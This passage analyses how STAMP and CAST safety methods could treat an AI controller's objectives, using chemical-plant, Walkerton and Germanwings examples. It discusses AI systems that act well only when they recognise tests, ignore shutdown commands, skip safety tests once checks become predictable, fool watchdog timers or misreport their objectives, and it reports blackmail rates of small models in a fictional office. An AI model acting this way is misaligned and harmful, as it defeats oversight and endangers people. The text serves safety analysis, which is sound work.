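Later material on CAST concentrates on context and beliefs. The 2016 course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe each controller by its responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the contextual reasons for them and the flaws in its mental model, with no separate line for goals. Leveson's 2019 CAST handbook seems to follow a similar pattern, judging by Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a software developer's summary of the handbook. In this summary, analysts record each component's mental model, flaws, context and contribution to the accident. They also explain why people thought they were doing the right thing, which assumes good intentions.

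The summary mentions values and self-interest, but lists them with regulation and insurance as social controls that can help keep a system safe. It uses "system goals" to mean the reason people created the system. A short summary could easily leave out individual goals, so the omission is weak evidence that Leveson changed her mind.

In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) says that autonomy and software introduce new causes of loss. Her remedy is still to enforce constraints on how the system behaves. These constraints apply whatever a controller's goals are, which is useful when nobody is sure of those goals, but they do not explain why a controller keeps pushing against them. Leveson does not seem to have withdrawn her 2004 requirement, but the analysis templates give it little support.

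### Intent specifications

Leveson also uses "intent" in a different sense. An intent specification is a design document that records what a system is for and why its designers made the choices they did. One of her examples is for TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it.

According to the TCAS specification, the system depends on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, so errors in that altitude may reduce the protection TCAS gives. The specification also includes the assumption behind this limitation. When TCAS was introduced, many aircraft measured altitude by air pressure, and the designers expected the problem to shrink as more aircraft switched to GPS. According to another entry, TCAS may stop working for up to 20 seconds if a pilot runs the self-test in flight. Links connect such entries to the hazard analysis and other parts of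 the design, so that engineers who later make a change can see which safety assumptions it affects.

The intent in these documents is that of the designers. An intent specification for an AI controller could record the objective that its developers meant to give it. Investigators would need this to show that the controller's objective had diverged from the intended one. They would also need to know what objective the system's actions served in practice, which they could not learn from a design document.

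### Which exclusions apply to a machine

Leveson's doubts about evidence apply only partly to an AI controller. Its account of its own reasons might be wrong, as a person's might, and investigators cannot inspect its objective directly the way they can a thermostat's setting. But they may be able to run the same system again under different conditions, which they cannot do with a pilot who died in the crash. Experiments would have to show how much they could learn this way. Since objectives are hard to observe, investigators should state how confident they are about them rather than leave them out.

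Leveson assumes by default that people have good intentions. She offers no data for this, but it is plausible, since most workers do not want to hurt their colleagues and pilots usually share the danger with their passengers. Nobody can assume the same of an AI controller just because it has been given a job. Whether it pursues what its developers wanted depends largely on how they trained it, and an investigation should include finding out whether it does.

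It would be just as unwise to assume that every AI controller has a bad objective. An analyst who did so might blame the objective and stop looking, much as earlier investigators did with the pilot, and never notice that the glucose sensor had drifted. The analyst should treat a machine's objective as an open question.

Leveson rejects blame on principle, and that rejection applies equally to machines. It rules out only judgments of fault, so an accident analysis can still describe a machine's objective.

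Leveson also borrows a practical test for choosing what to investigate from the safety researcher William Haddon. He advised engineers to look for factors that are feasible to change, that they have the most control over, and whose change would prevent large classes of accidents, rather than to rank causes by importance. For people, this test usually favours the context, because an airline can redesign a display more easily than it can change what its pilots want. For an AI controller, it may favour the objective as well. The developers control the training, and many copies of the system could share the same divergent objective, so correcting it once might prevent accidents wherever those copies are in use. Retraining might not work reliably, but by Haddon's test the objective would still be worth investigating.

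## Where a controller's objective appears in the control loop

Leveson takes four conditions for control from Ashby, the first of which is that the controller must have a goal. In the next chapter, she classifies the flaws that can make a control loop unsafe, and includes flaws that match the other three conditions but none that match the goal. The forms that analysts fill in for CAST also have no line for what a controller was trying to achieve.

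### A condition without a matching flaw

| Condition | What the controller needs | Matching flaws in the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A goal, such as keeping the process at a set point | None |
| Action | A way to affect the process, through actuators | Actuators that work badly or late, and commands that conflict with another controller's |
| Model | A model of the process | Process models that are inconsistent, incomplete or incorrect |
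| Observability | A way to find out the state of the process, through sensors | Inaccurate sensors, and missing, inadequate or delayed feedback |

The classification also includes faulty control algorithms, wrong or missing information from outside, disturbances, and failures in the process itself. Leveson says the classification comes from examining each part of a standard control loop. Her diagram of that loop includes both "control algorithms" and "set points", but her diagram of the flaws keeps the algorithm and leaves out the set points.

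She does not explain the omission. One likely reason is that STAMP defines the goal as the safety constraints the controller has to enforce. An analyst who starts from that definition assumes the goal is right and will look for the fault elsewhere.

The cruise control in a car shows what this can miss. In a simple design that Leveson describes, the algorithm adjusts the throttle in proportion to the gap between the desired speed and the current speed:

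throttle = k × (desired speed − current speed)

Suppose the engineer has chosen the constant k well, the speedometer is accurate and the throttle is responsive, but the desired speed is 130 kilometres per hour on a road with a limit of 80. The car will still go too fast. If the driver entered 130, the analyst can record a wrong input from another controller. But if the system had arrived at 130 by itself, no entry in the classification would describe the problem exactly.

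### Where an analyst could put it

The category of unsafe inputs covers wrong or missing instructions and information from higher levels. In Leveson's example from the Black Hawk shootdown, the F-15 pilots had a list of aircraft types that needed a different radio mode because those aircraft lacked anti-jamming equipment, but the Black Hawks were missing from the list. A controller can receive a wrong objective in the same way, for instance if a doctor enters the wrong target for a patient's blood sugar. But this category would not cover an insulin algorithm that received the right target and had learned to pursue something else.

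A controller's objective fits more easily in the control algorithm. Leveson writes that an algorithm may be unsafe from the start, or may become unsafe when the process changes or the algorithm is badly modified. In her examples, the goal is sound but the procedure stops serving it, whereas a controller with a wrong objective may have a procedure that serves that objective very well. The Ariane 5 rocket reused the Ariane 4's inertial reference software but flew a different trajectory, and was lost shortly after launch. The designers of early pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the device was programmed, but doctors later used pacemakers in children.

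An analyst could stretch "inadequate control algorithm" to cover a wrong objective as well as errors such as a late command. This might even be natural for an AI system trained as a single network, which may have no separate part that holds the goal. But the two problems can respond differently to a repair. Correcting a command that comes too late probably solves the problem. If programmers block one unsafe action by a capable controller with a wrong objective, however, the controller may find another way to the same end, and the label "inadequate algorithm" would give them no reason to look for one.

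Leveson connects algorithms to goals when the controller is a person. A driver may change how they drive because they now want to arrive by a certain time or have learned how the car responds. She describes the algorithms of automated controllers as "basically static" apart from periodic updates, and says engineers know what the algorithm is and can evaluate it. That was a reasonable description of most software in 2011, but it fits poorly with a controller that learned its behaviour by trial and error, because its engineers never wrote the algorithm down and may not be able to work it out from the finished system.

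The other possible place for the objective is context. Leveson accepts that analysts can treat value systems as inputs to the controller, but says this "oversimplifies their role and origin". She also considers it premature to classify the influences that shape behaviour. She does not explain further, but one difference is that values tend to persist and affect what a person does with every sensor reading, while the readings themselves can change from one second to the next. She is writing about human decisions, so the passage gives no direct guidance on AI controllers.

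*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) extends STPA to examine why unsafe actions can seem appropriate to the people taking them. A newer procedure comes closer to supplying the missing entry. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), by a co-author of the STPA handbook, sorts the ways an accident could happen into four classes. In one class, the controller acts unsafely even though an input correctly showed the danger. For the Mars lander, this would mean the software cut the engines in the air while the touchdown signal correctly showed that the lander was still flying. The analyst then asks why the controller would make this decision.

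Thomas's list of common causes begins with "Responsibilities (e.g., desired end states)", before control algorithms and process models. He says responsibilities may be fixed in the design, selected in real time, or developed and changed by the controller. The last possibility could include an end state that nobody assigned. But "responsibilities" usually means assigned duties, and the controller in his example from a real project has its responsibility "by design". An analyst could list an AI controller's official duties under this heading without ever asking what its actions tended towards in practice.

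### Two controllers that make the same choice

An invented example shows when the missing entry matters. Two AI controllers each run a chemical plant. Before restarting the reactor, each should carry out a safety test, which delays production. Suppose that a controller skips the test when

B > w·p·L + q·S

B is the benefit of skipping the test, here the extra production. L is the loss if the reactor explodes, and p is the controller's estimate of the chance of an explosion. The weight w is how much harm counts for the controller. At 1, a unit of harm counts as much as a unit of production, and at 0.2 it counts a fifth as much. q is the chance that somebody checks whether the test took place, and S is the penalty for skipping it, such as losing permission to run restarts.

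Let B be 5, L be 100 and the true chance of an explosion be 0.10. The plant then loses 10 on average by skipping the test, twice what it gains. At first nobody checks, so q is 0.

The first controller is misinformed. It gives harm its full weight (w = 1) but estimates the chance of an explosion at 0.02, perhaps because it never received reports of earlier near misses. Its weighted expected harm from skipping the test is 1 × 0.02 × 100 = 2. The second controller is largely indifferent to harm. It correctly estimates the chance at 0.10 but gives harm a weight of only 0.2, so its weighted expected harm is 0.2 × 0.10 × 100 = 2. Both values are below 5, so both controllers skip the test.

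| Situation | Misinformed controller (w = 1) | Indifferent controller (w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| No checks, original estimates | Cost 2, skips | Cost 2, skips |
| No checks, correct information | Cost 10, tests | Cost 2, skips |
| Certain check, penalty of 10, original estimates | Cost 12, tests | Cost 12, tests |

Correcting the information fixes the misinformed controller but not the indifferent one, whose information was already correct. At the true chance of 0.10, any controller with a weight below 0.5 would skip the test, however good its sensors were.

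If checking is certain and the penalty is 10, both controllers run the test, and the manager who introduces the checks does not need to know why either had been skipping it. A safety constraint can therefore work on a controller whose objective nobody understands. Leveson gives a more benign example of the same principle. If every aircraft chose the best path for itself, too many could arrive at a popular airport at once. Air traffic control prevents this while leaving the airlines as free as possible to pursue their own goals.

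The right remedy still depends on the objective. The misinformed controller would keep testing without supervision if the manager corrected its estimate, but the indifferent controller would stop testing as soon as the checks stopped, even after years of perfect compliance. Checking alone would also leave the misinformed controller's false estimate uncorrected, which could lead to other unsafe decisions that nobody was checking.

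Random checks on a third of restarts would be enough, because with a penalty of 10 the indifferent controller's cost is 2 + 10q, which passes 5 once q is above 0.3. But this works only if the controller cannot tell which restarts will be checked. If it can, q is 1 for those restarts and 0 for the rest. It would then skip the tests on the unchecked two thirds, and the inspectors would find no skipped tests.

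Leveson's analysis of the contaminated water supply in Walkerton, Ontario, in 2000 describes a real case with some of these features. Officials warned the provincial government that closing its water-testing programme would endanger public health, but the government dismissed their concerns. In 1997 a memo warned that cutbacks could expose the environment ministry to lawsuits for negligence. The government responded by passing a law that barred people from suing it if the minister failed to apply environmental regulations. In the terms of the example, the government reduced S when warned about it, but did not act on the warning about L.

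This looks like a controller that gave little weight to harm, but the senior people responsible may also, or instead, have underestimated how likely harm was. The public inquiry found evidence that they had considered the risks manageable, but none that anyone had properly assessed them. Leveson mentions goals in her account of the accident, saying that practices drifted towards cutting budgets, government and red tape at the expense of safety. Her classification of flaws has no entry for goals, although the account would be hard to follow without them.

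### Separating beliefs from objectives

One skipped test reveals little about why the controller skipped it. An investigator who knew B and L, and knew that nobody was checking, could conclude only that w·p was below 0.05. By varying the benefit, the investigator might find that the controller starts skipping when B rises above 2. The investigator would then know that w·p is 0.02, but not the separate values of w and p. A weight of 1 with an estimate of 0.02 fits the behaviour as well as a weight of 0.2 with an estimate of 0.10, and so do many other pairs.

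Varying the size of the loss would not help, since L multiplies the same product. The investigator would have to change one factor and hold the other fixed, for example by giving the controller convincing evidence that the true chance is 0.10. The misinformed controller would then skip only for a benefit above 10, while the indifferent one would still skip for any benefit above 2. Researchers can try this on AI systems by changing the context and watching whether the behaviour changes, though they also need a way to tell whether the system accepted the new information.

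This assumes that the controller follows the inequality. Without an assumption about how a controller makes decisions, the problem becomes much harder, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied how a machine could infer what people want from what they do, but the mathematics applies to other agents too. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's rationality and biases, so a mistaken estimate like the misinformed controller's would belong there. An observer sees only the policy, which is what the agent does in each situation.

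Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner P such that P(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. So even an observer who knew exactly what an agent would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function on that basis.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot solve the problem by rejecting such a planner as contrived and preferring the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Suppose an agent competently pursues some reward. Reversing both parts gives an agent that has the opposite reward and always does what scores worst by it. Its behaviour is identical, and the program is hardly any longer. Other absurd explanations are also among the simplest, including an agent with no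 preferences whose planner just produces the observed behaviour. This part of the argument is less formal than the theorem, because program length depends on the programming language.

A controller that skips safety tests might be competently saving time, or it might have the objective of wasting time and be extremely bad at it. Any sensible investigator would reject the second explanation, but because the behaviour fits both, they would have to rely on an assumption about how agents work. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and say that nobody can infer preferences without them. They also note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

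CAST's working rule that nobody comes to work to do a bad job is an assumption of this kind. An analyst who applied it to the indifferent controller would infer that the controller had underestimated the danger, and would recommend giving it better information. An analyst studying an AI controller needs a different assumption and should write it down, because the conclusion may depend on it.

The theorem is less discouraging in practice than it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish their result from a milder ambiguity that an observer can resolve by seeing an agent in enough different environments. If the inequality is roughly right, the ambiguity between w and p is of this milder kind. The theorem also applies only to inferences from behaviour, and an investigator may have other evidence, such as records of the system's training.

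### When the AI system is the process being controlled

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) catalogues ways that people could lose control of advanced AI. The AI system's goals have a different place in this loop, because the AI system is part of the controlled process. The controller is human, for example the staff of a company that provides an AI service. The staff can update the system, add safeguards or shut it down.

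One entry in the catalogue describes an AI system whose goals differ from those its designer intended and its controller assumed. The system obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. The people controlling it commit the unsafe control action by not using the kill switch or by using it for the wrong length of time. Barrett and colleagues attribute this to a failure of the controller's process model, because the people were wrong about the system's goals.

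The catalogue describes several ways a human can be wrong about the system's objective. The developers may have trained the system on a score that did not quite measure what they wanted. Training may have produced a different objective even though the score measured the right thing. Or the system may behave well in tests because it recognises them, and pursue its own objective when detection is less likely. In all these cases, the catalogue places the flaw in the human's beliefs.

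Barrett and colleagues return to the same divergent goal when they discuss the controlled process. They treat it there as behaviour the designer did not intend, in which the AI system fails to carry out commands. Their list also includes a system that refuses a command because obeying would violate a safety constraint, so disobedience alone does not show that the objective is bad.

Both descriptions make sense from the supervisor's position. To a supervisor, an AI system's objective is a fact about the process, like the temperature of a reactor, and a mistake about it is a false belief like any other. Placing the flaw in the supervisor's process model can also lead to the right remedy. If the managers of the chemical plant learned that their controller gave harm a weight of only 0.2, they would have good reason to start checking on it. But somebody would still have to investigate the controller's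 objective for them to learn this.

The catalogue classifies a human controller's conflicting interests as a flaw in that person's own decision-making, whereas it classifies an AI system's divergent goal as a flaw in somebody else's beliefs. Barrett and colleagues describe people who know they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to, because their business depends on it or powerful investors would object. These people may have an accurate picture of the danger, so the problem is at least partly what they want. The catalogue lists this case under inadequate control algorithms.

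An analyst could extend the second approach to AI controllers, but Barrett and colleagues do not. They state that their paper does not cover automated AI controllers or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the objectives people intend. The paper is therefore weak evidence about whether STAMP could represent an AI controller with a divergent objective.

In their demonstration, the questions an analyst asks about a failure depend on where the analyst draws the control loop. In this hypothetical case, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read chat messages and flag plans for bombings. Human overseers check samples of what it did and did not flag, and can adjust it. The original diagram shows the agent as part of the controlled process, but the agent also decides which conversations to flag, so an analyst could draw it as the controller of the flagging. If the agent recognised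 a threat and did not flag it, an analyst using the original diagram would probably ask why the overseers had trusted the agent. An analyst using the redrawn diagram would also have to ask why the agent made that decision.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) also puts the AI on the controlled side. It shares an author, Sean Fillingham, with the earlier paper, so the two are not fully independent examples. It uses STPA and two related methods to study a generic AI company whose models write code for it. The analysis is based on public documents, which did not name who would carry out four control actions, including pausing or restricting the AI. The documents named a controller who could temporarily expand the AI's use before an audit, but none who could reduce it.

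The company should fix these gaps whether or not its models have divergent objectives, just as certain checking worked for both controllers in the chemical plants. Carlucci and colleagues describe such findings as properties of the deployment system, not of the model. They recommend using their methods alongside evaluations of the models themselves, so those evaluations would be the main way to find out what a model pursues.

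## How the method treats people who mean to cause harm

Safety engineers can usually assume that the people in a control structure want the system to work, but security engineers have to protect systems from people who want to rob, disable or destroy them. Leveson has extended her method to security, mostly to deal with attackers who deceive a controller. The crash of Germanwings flight 9525 in 2015 is a harder case, because the controller himself, the co-pilot, meant to cause the loss.

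### STPA-Sec

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) presents STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for protecting complex systems against cyberattacks. Analysts start as they would for safety, by deciding which losses are unacceptable. They then identify the hazards, which security engineers call vulnerabilities, that could lead to those losses. Next they draw the control structure and list the unsafe control actions. They don't consider intent until the last step, when they work out why each action might occur and include the possibility that somebody causes it on purpose.

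In the earlier example of the airliner's automatic brakes, one loss is an injury to passengers, one hazard is that the aircraft slows down too little after landing, and one unsafe control action is failing to brake even though the crew has armed the system. In an ordinary STPA, the analyst might find that the wheels can slide on a wet runway and turn too slowly, so the computer's process model still shows the aircraft in the air. For STPA-Sec, the analyst asks how an adversary could cause the same error. The adversary might fake a low wheel speed, block the correct reading, delay it by flooding the channel with traffic, or cut the power to the sensors. The analyst also considers cases where the computer gives the right command but an adversary's command switches the brakes into a different mode.

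In all these scenarios the adversary is outside the controller and interferes with its inputs or outputs. The brake computer still has the objective its designers gave it.

### The argument that intent need not be known

Young and Leveson want analysts to concentrate less on threats and more on the system states that threats exploit. They describe safety engineers as preventing losses from unintentional actions by benevolent people, and security engineers as preventing losses from intentional actions by malevolent people. The main difference is intent, which may never be possible to determine, but they think this may not matter if engineers put most of their effort into preventing the loss. For example, a nuclear power plant must produce electricity without releasing radioactivity, whether the danger comes from a worn pump or a saboteur.

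They also have a practical reason to focus on vulnerabilities instead of attackers. Security teams often begin by asking who might attack, with what motives and skills, and then defend the most likely routes. But there are many possible attackers and little reliable information about them, and a defence designed for one may not stop another. A system probably has far fewer vulnerabilities than threats, and its engineers control the design. Removing a vulnerability may stop attackers nobody had thought of, including insiders.

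One of their examples is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. On their account, the control system registered the centrifuges as spinning more slowly than they were, and commanded them to speed up when they were already at maximum speed. A faulty sensor could have led to the same command. A mechanical speed limiter would have protected the centrifuges in either case.

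Young and Leveson tell analysts to postpone considering intent. Leveson has since gone further, calling intent irrelevant to safety engineering when the consequences are the same. That is true of the limiter, which works regardless of why the command was given. It is less true of safeguards that rely on failures being independent. Suppose an aircraft has two wheel-speed sensors, and each fails on one landing in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together on one landing in a million. An attacker who can disable one sensor may be able to disable the other on the same landing, in which case the one-in-a-million figure does not apply.

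### What the attacker will try next

Engineers who applied STPA-Sec to a hybrid vehicle's battery management system found several limitations and proposed improvements. They added prompts for the analyst, such as tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm inserted into the controller, and deliberate congestion of a feedback channel. Other critics object that STPA helps analysts find ways a control loop can fail, but not ways somebody might make it fail. To describe an attack, an analyst also needs to consider the attacker's goals and capabilities, and which parts of the system they can reach.

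Later work tries to fill this gap. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (2019) notes that the security analysis comes after the safety analysis, as part of the search for causes, and that few studies had examined whether this arrangement could be improved. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* proposes a modified version and compares it with the original on the same example. Sandt and Williams (2022), in *Technique for Managing STPA Results in Physical Security Applications*, point out that STPA produces a lot of output and does not rank it. To make the results more manageable, they used fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of events that lead to a loss.

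An unranked list is a bigger problem when analysing attacks than when analysing accidents. If engineers install a better wheel sensor, an attacker may target the power supply instead, whereas a wet runway does not adapt. The analyst has to guess which of the remaining routes the attacker would prefer, which depends partly on the attacker's objective.

Young and Leveson have a reasonable reply, since they offer STPA-Sec as an addition to traditional security methods, not a replacement. Analysts can still study particular attackers, and will do it better once they know which system states are dangerous. Limiting the system's behaviour can also block routes of attack that nobody listed. The hazard analysis method in *SAFE and Secure* is similar. It separates an error's immediate effects on a component from the error's cause, but keeps a model of the adversary in the same framework.

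Leveson also reports that systems-theoretic methods did better than traditional ones in all of the roughly one hundred comparisons so far. Those comparisons cover safety as well as security, and they don't settle this objection, because a method could find more scenarios than others and still be poor at predicting how an opponent will react to a repair.

### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The *Final Report* (2016) from BEA, France's civil aviation investigation agency, describes what happened. The captain left the cockpit a few minutes after the aircraft reached cruising altitude. Half a minute later the co-pilot changed the altitude set on the autopilot from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, and the aircraft began to descend. He did not answer air traffic controllers,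 calls from the cabin or knocking on the cockpit door, which he kept locked. The descent lasted about ten minutes.

In STAMP's terms, the co-pilot was the controller and the new altitude setting was the unsafe control action. The autopilot carried it out correctly, and the flight recorders showed no faults that could have contributed. An automatic warning to pull up sounded in the last 25 seconds. A better chart or a less confusing computer might have kept the crew at Cali away from the mountains, but better information about the aircraft's position would have made no difference here because the co-pilot was flying towards the ground on purpose.

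The investigators had to infer the Germanwings co-pilot's intention. The voice recorder picked up his breathing until a few seconds before impact, and the target speed changed several times during the descent, so he had not simply collapsed. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, he had briefly selected 100 feet several times while alone in the cockpit, which the BEA thinks may have been a rehearsal. A mistake could perhaps explain one wrong setting, but not the repeated altitude selections and speed changes.

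The BEA's investigations are not meant to apportion blame or liability, but its statement of causes begins with "the deliberate and planned action of the co-pilot". That statement is a good precedent for an analyst who wants to record an objective without passing moral judgment.

The co-pilot is an imperfect example of a controller with accurate beliefs and a harmful objective. He had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, and BEA thinks he had probably lost touch with reality to some extent. He knew what the aircraft was doing, but his beliefs about his own life may have been badly distorted. The evidence is not enough to fully separate what he wanted from how his illness affected his judgment.

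### What the context explains

An analyst could still put most of the usual CAST questions to this crash, and BEA's findings answer many of them.

| Question about context | What BEA found | What it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Why did he still have a medical certificate? | After a depression in 2008–09, his certificate would become invalid if he relapsed, but it did not require regular checks by a psychiatrist | The European regulator should set conditions for following up pilots with a history of mental illness |
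| Why did he not report his illness? | He probably feared losing his career, and he had no insurance against loss of income | Airlines should reduce the social and financial costs of losing a licence for medical reasons, and promote peer support |
| Why did he not fly openly under treatment? | Germany, like most European countries, treated depression as a reason to ground a pilot | The regulator should define when pilots may fly on antidepressants under medical supervision |
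| Why did his doctors not report him? | They could be punished for breaching confidentiality, and the law did not define the "imminent danger" that would justify it | Authorities should issue clear rules on reporting and protect doctors who follow them |
| Why could nobody get into the cockpit? | The door could withstand forced entry, a security measure introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001 | No change to the door |

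The co-pilot had borrowed about €41,000 towards his training. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, his insurance would have made a single payment of €58,799, roughly the cost of the training, but would not have replaced his future salary. In a December 2014 email, he wrote that the waiver on his medical certificate was making it hard to get more insurance. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Doctors had written him several sick notes, but Germanwings did not receive all of them, and he flew during some of the periods they covered.

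BEA could make these recommendations without knowing why the pilot wanted to crash the aircraft, which supports Young and Leveson's argument. A rule that gets sick pilots out of the cockpit could prevent both a deliberate crash and an ordinary error by a pilot too unwell to concentrate.

In CAST, Leveson assumes by default that people have good intentions and asks why their decisions made sense at the time. This is useful for understanding why the co-pilot hid his illness. He had a lot to lose, and his employer and regulator could change that. The assumption fails for his decision to set the altitude to 100 feet, and the question is nearly useless there because the only answer is that he wanted to crash. The pressures in the table do not explain that decision, since many pilots have debts and some have depression, but almost none of them crash on purpose.

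An investigator can ask why a pilot wanted to crash, but the answer soon goes beyond aviation safety. AeroSafety World's *The Rogue Pilot Phenomenon* (2016) points out that such cases take investigators into the personal and often private lives of the crew. What they learn may be hard to use. The specialists BEA consulted generally agreed that nobody can predict the onset of a sudden psychosis. Most of them opposed extensive psychiatric testing of all pilots, which would keep healthy pilots from flying while they waited for pointless checks.

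### Where the intent changed the remedy

The cockpit door shows why engineers sometimes need to know the intent of the person they are designing for. If the pilots do not answer, a crew member outside can type an emergency code. A buzzer sounds in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and if nobody inside responds, the door unlocks for five seconds. This lets the crew in if the pilots are unconscious, but a pilot who wants to keep others out can move a switch to "lock", which also disables the keypad for five minutes. The two situations may look the same to the person outside. Unlike the limiter on the centrifuges, the emergency code protects against an incapacitated controller but not a hostile one.

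The two-pilot rule has a similar weakness. Under the "1% rule", aviation medicine accepts some risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. BEA points out that this fails if the second pilot is outside the cockpit or the first is trying to crash. In Morocco in 1994, a captain deliberately flew an airliner into the ground, and the co-pilot, who was in the cockpit, could not stop him. BEA therefore suggests that the target for undetected mental disorders that could lead to a deliberate crash should be at least 100 times stricter, or 0.01 percent, though it admits this may be hard to achieve. An analyst who treated intent as irrelevant would have had no reason to set a separate target.

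Regulators had strengthened cockpit doors, assuming that the threat came from the passenger cabin. This fits Young and Leveson's warning about defences designed for the wrong threat. If analysts had started from the dangerous state, in which someone who wants to crash the aircraft has sole control of it, they might have noticed that this person could already be in the cockpit.

But noticing this would not have told them which door to fit. BEA considered fingerprint access, a key that a pilot would take when leaving, and moving the door so that the lavatory was on the cockpit side. It found that these ideas either weakened security or added cost for little or no security benefit. It recommended no change because it considered an attack from outside the cockpit more threatening than another crash like this one. That decision depended on comparing two kinds of adversary, the sort of threat assessment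 that STPA-Sec leaves until late.

After the crash, *The System Theoretic Accident Modelling and Process (STAMP) of medical pilot knock-out* extended STPA, Leveson's method, to pilot behaviour and treated homicide-suicide as a special subtype of pilot incapacitation. The grouping makes sense because both leave an aircraft without a safe pilot, but a designer who took it too literally might wrongly assume that the emergency door code protects against both.

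Another STPA study looked at a future cockpit with a remote co-pilot on the ground and automation that monitors the pilot's health and the commands the pilot enters. Checking commands is promising because an altitude setting of 100 feet over the Alps is dangerous whatever the pilot's reason. The Germanwings aircraft was transmitting its selected altitude, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it. Even if controllers had seen it, nobody on the ground could have taken control. A remote override could solve that problem, but it would also give attackers a new target.

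### What carries over to an AI controller

The easiest lesson to transfer is to put limits where the controller cannot remove them. A device that caps the dose from an insulin pump protects the patient only if the algorithm cannot raise the cap or work around it, for example by giving many small doses.

Engineers should also check whether a safeguard was designed only for passive failures, as the emergency door code was. For example, many computers have a watchdog timer, which restarts them if they stop sending a regular signal. The timer can catch frozen software, but an AI controller pursuing the wrong objective might keep sending the signal on time.

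Self-reporting is another weak point. Aviation relied on pilots to declare that they were unfit, and BEA doubts that this works when the illness affects the pilot's judgment or when the pilot has more to lose by speaking up. An AI controller asked whether its objective has diverged may likewise be unable to tell, or may have reason to answer falsely because of that objective.

STPA-Sec helps less with the divergent objective itself, because its typical adversary deceives a controller or hijacks its commands. The closest match among the added prompts is the manipulated control algorithm, which would fit an AI system that an attacker had altered. But if the objective came from the developers' own training, an analyst looking for an intruder would not find one. The insider is a better comparison. BEA's findings on medical checks and reporting show how much an analyst can learn by asking who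 put a controller in charge and what they knew about it.

Some of the remedies for pilots have no obvious equivalent for an AI controller. Better insurance, for example, will not make it more honest, because it has no salary to lose or training loan to repay.

The largest difference is that pilots like the co-pilot are rare. BEA searched for cases since 1980 in which a crew member crashed deliberately, or may have, or in which a mental disorder affected flight safety. It found only 12, though it warns that such events are under-reported. Given so few cases, it is reasonable not to put every pilot through long psychiatric examinations. The copies of an AI model, by contrast, could all share one divergent objective. The developer can also examine one copy at length without taking the others out of service, so the specialists' argument against extensive testing of pilots does not apply to AI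 models.

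## Testing whether an AI's behaviour comes from its objectives or its context

Investigators of an AI controller can run another AI system in the situation where the accident happened, and they can rerun the same system after changing the situation. BEA's investigators could not repeat the Germanwings flight with a different pilot, or see what the same co-pilot would have done in better health. Since 2025, researchers have done many experiments of this kind on AI systems. Most used large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can send emails, edit files and run programs if somebody connects them to the right tools.

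### The substitution test

People who investigate human error carry out half of this experiment in their heads. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, describes a "substitution test" devised by Johnston, a human factors specialist and airline training captain. The investigator imagines replacing the person who acted unsafely with someone who has the same job and similar experience, then asks whether the substitute would have acted differently, given how events looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", Johnston thinks blaming the individual only obscures the faults in the system.

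Reason discusses aircraft technicians who each missed a crack in a fuselage because they inspected it from the ground with a flashlight. One did it to save effort. Another was on a short-handed shift with the aircraft about to leave, and found that the work stand was broken and there were no strong lights. Both broke the same procedure. A conscientious substitute would probably have fetched the work stand in the first case, but could have done little about the broken stand in the second.

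The test's result depends on who the substitute is. If everybody on the shift saves effort the same way, a colleague would have missed the crack too, and the test would clear the technician. With people, that is usually sensible because, as Reason points out, when different people keep having the same accident, something about the workplace must be contributing.

The same reasoning could mislead with AI systems. Several companies might train their models in similar ways and give them all the same bad objective. An investigator who swapped one model for another would then see no change in behaviour, and might wrongly blame the situation. Swapping in a second copy of the same model would be even less useful. The investigator therefore has to vary the situation as well.

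An AI's behaviour should depend on both its objectives and its context. Sugar, unlike sand, dissolves in water, but it doesn't dissolve in a dry jar. Philosophers call solubility a disposition, a property that shows only under certain conditions. An objective could work similarly. A controller that tends to keep itself running has no reason to do anything unusual until somebody tries to switch it off. An experimenter should therefore expect some models to behave worse than others, some situations to bring out worse behaviour, and the same change of situation to affect some models more than others.

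All three effects appear in *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, which tested small language models in a fictional office where they could blackmail an executive. The experimenters ran each model with its original instructions, and again with three extra lines saying that all strategies were acceptable.

| Model | Blackmail rate, original instructions | Blackmail rate, permissive instructions |
|---|---|---|
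| Ministral 8B | 18% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% |

Someone who tested only Ministral would blame the instructions, and someone who compared the models under permissive instructions would blame Ministral, but each would have found only part of the explanation. The zeros are harder to interpret, since a small model might score zero only because it can't plan blackmail.

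### The 2025 blackmail study

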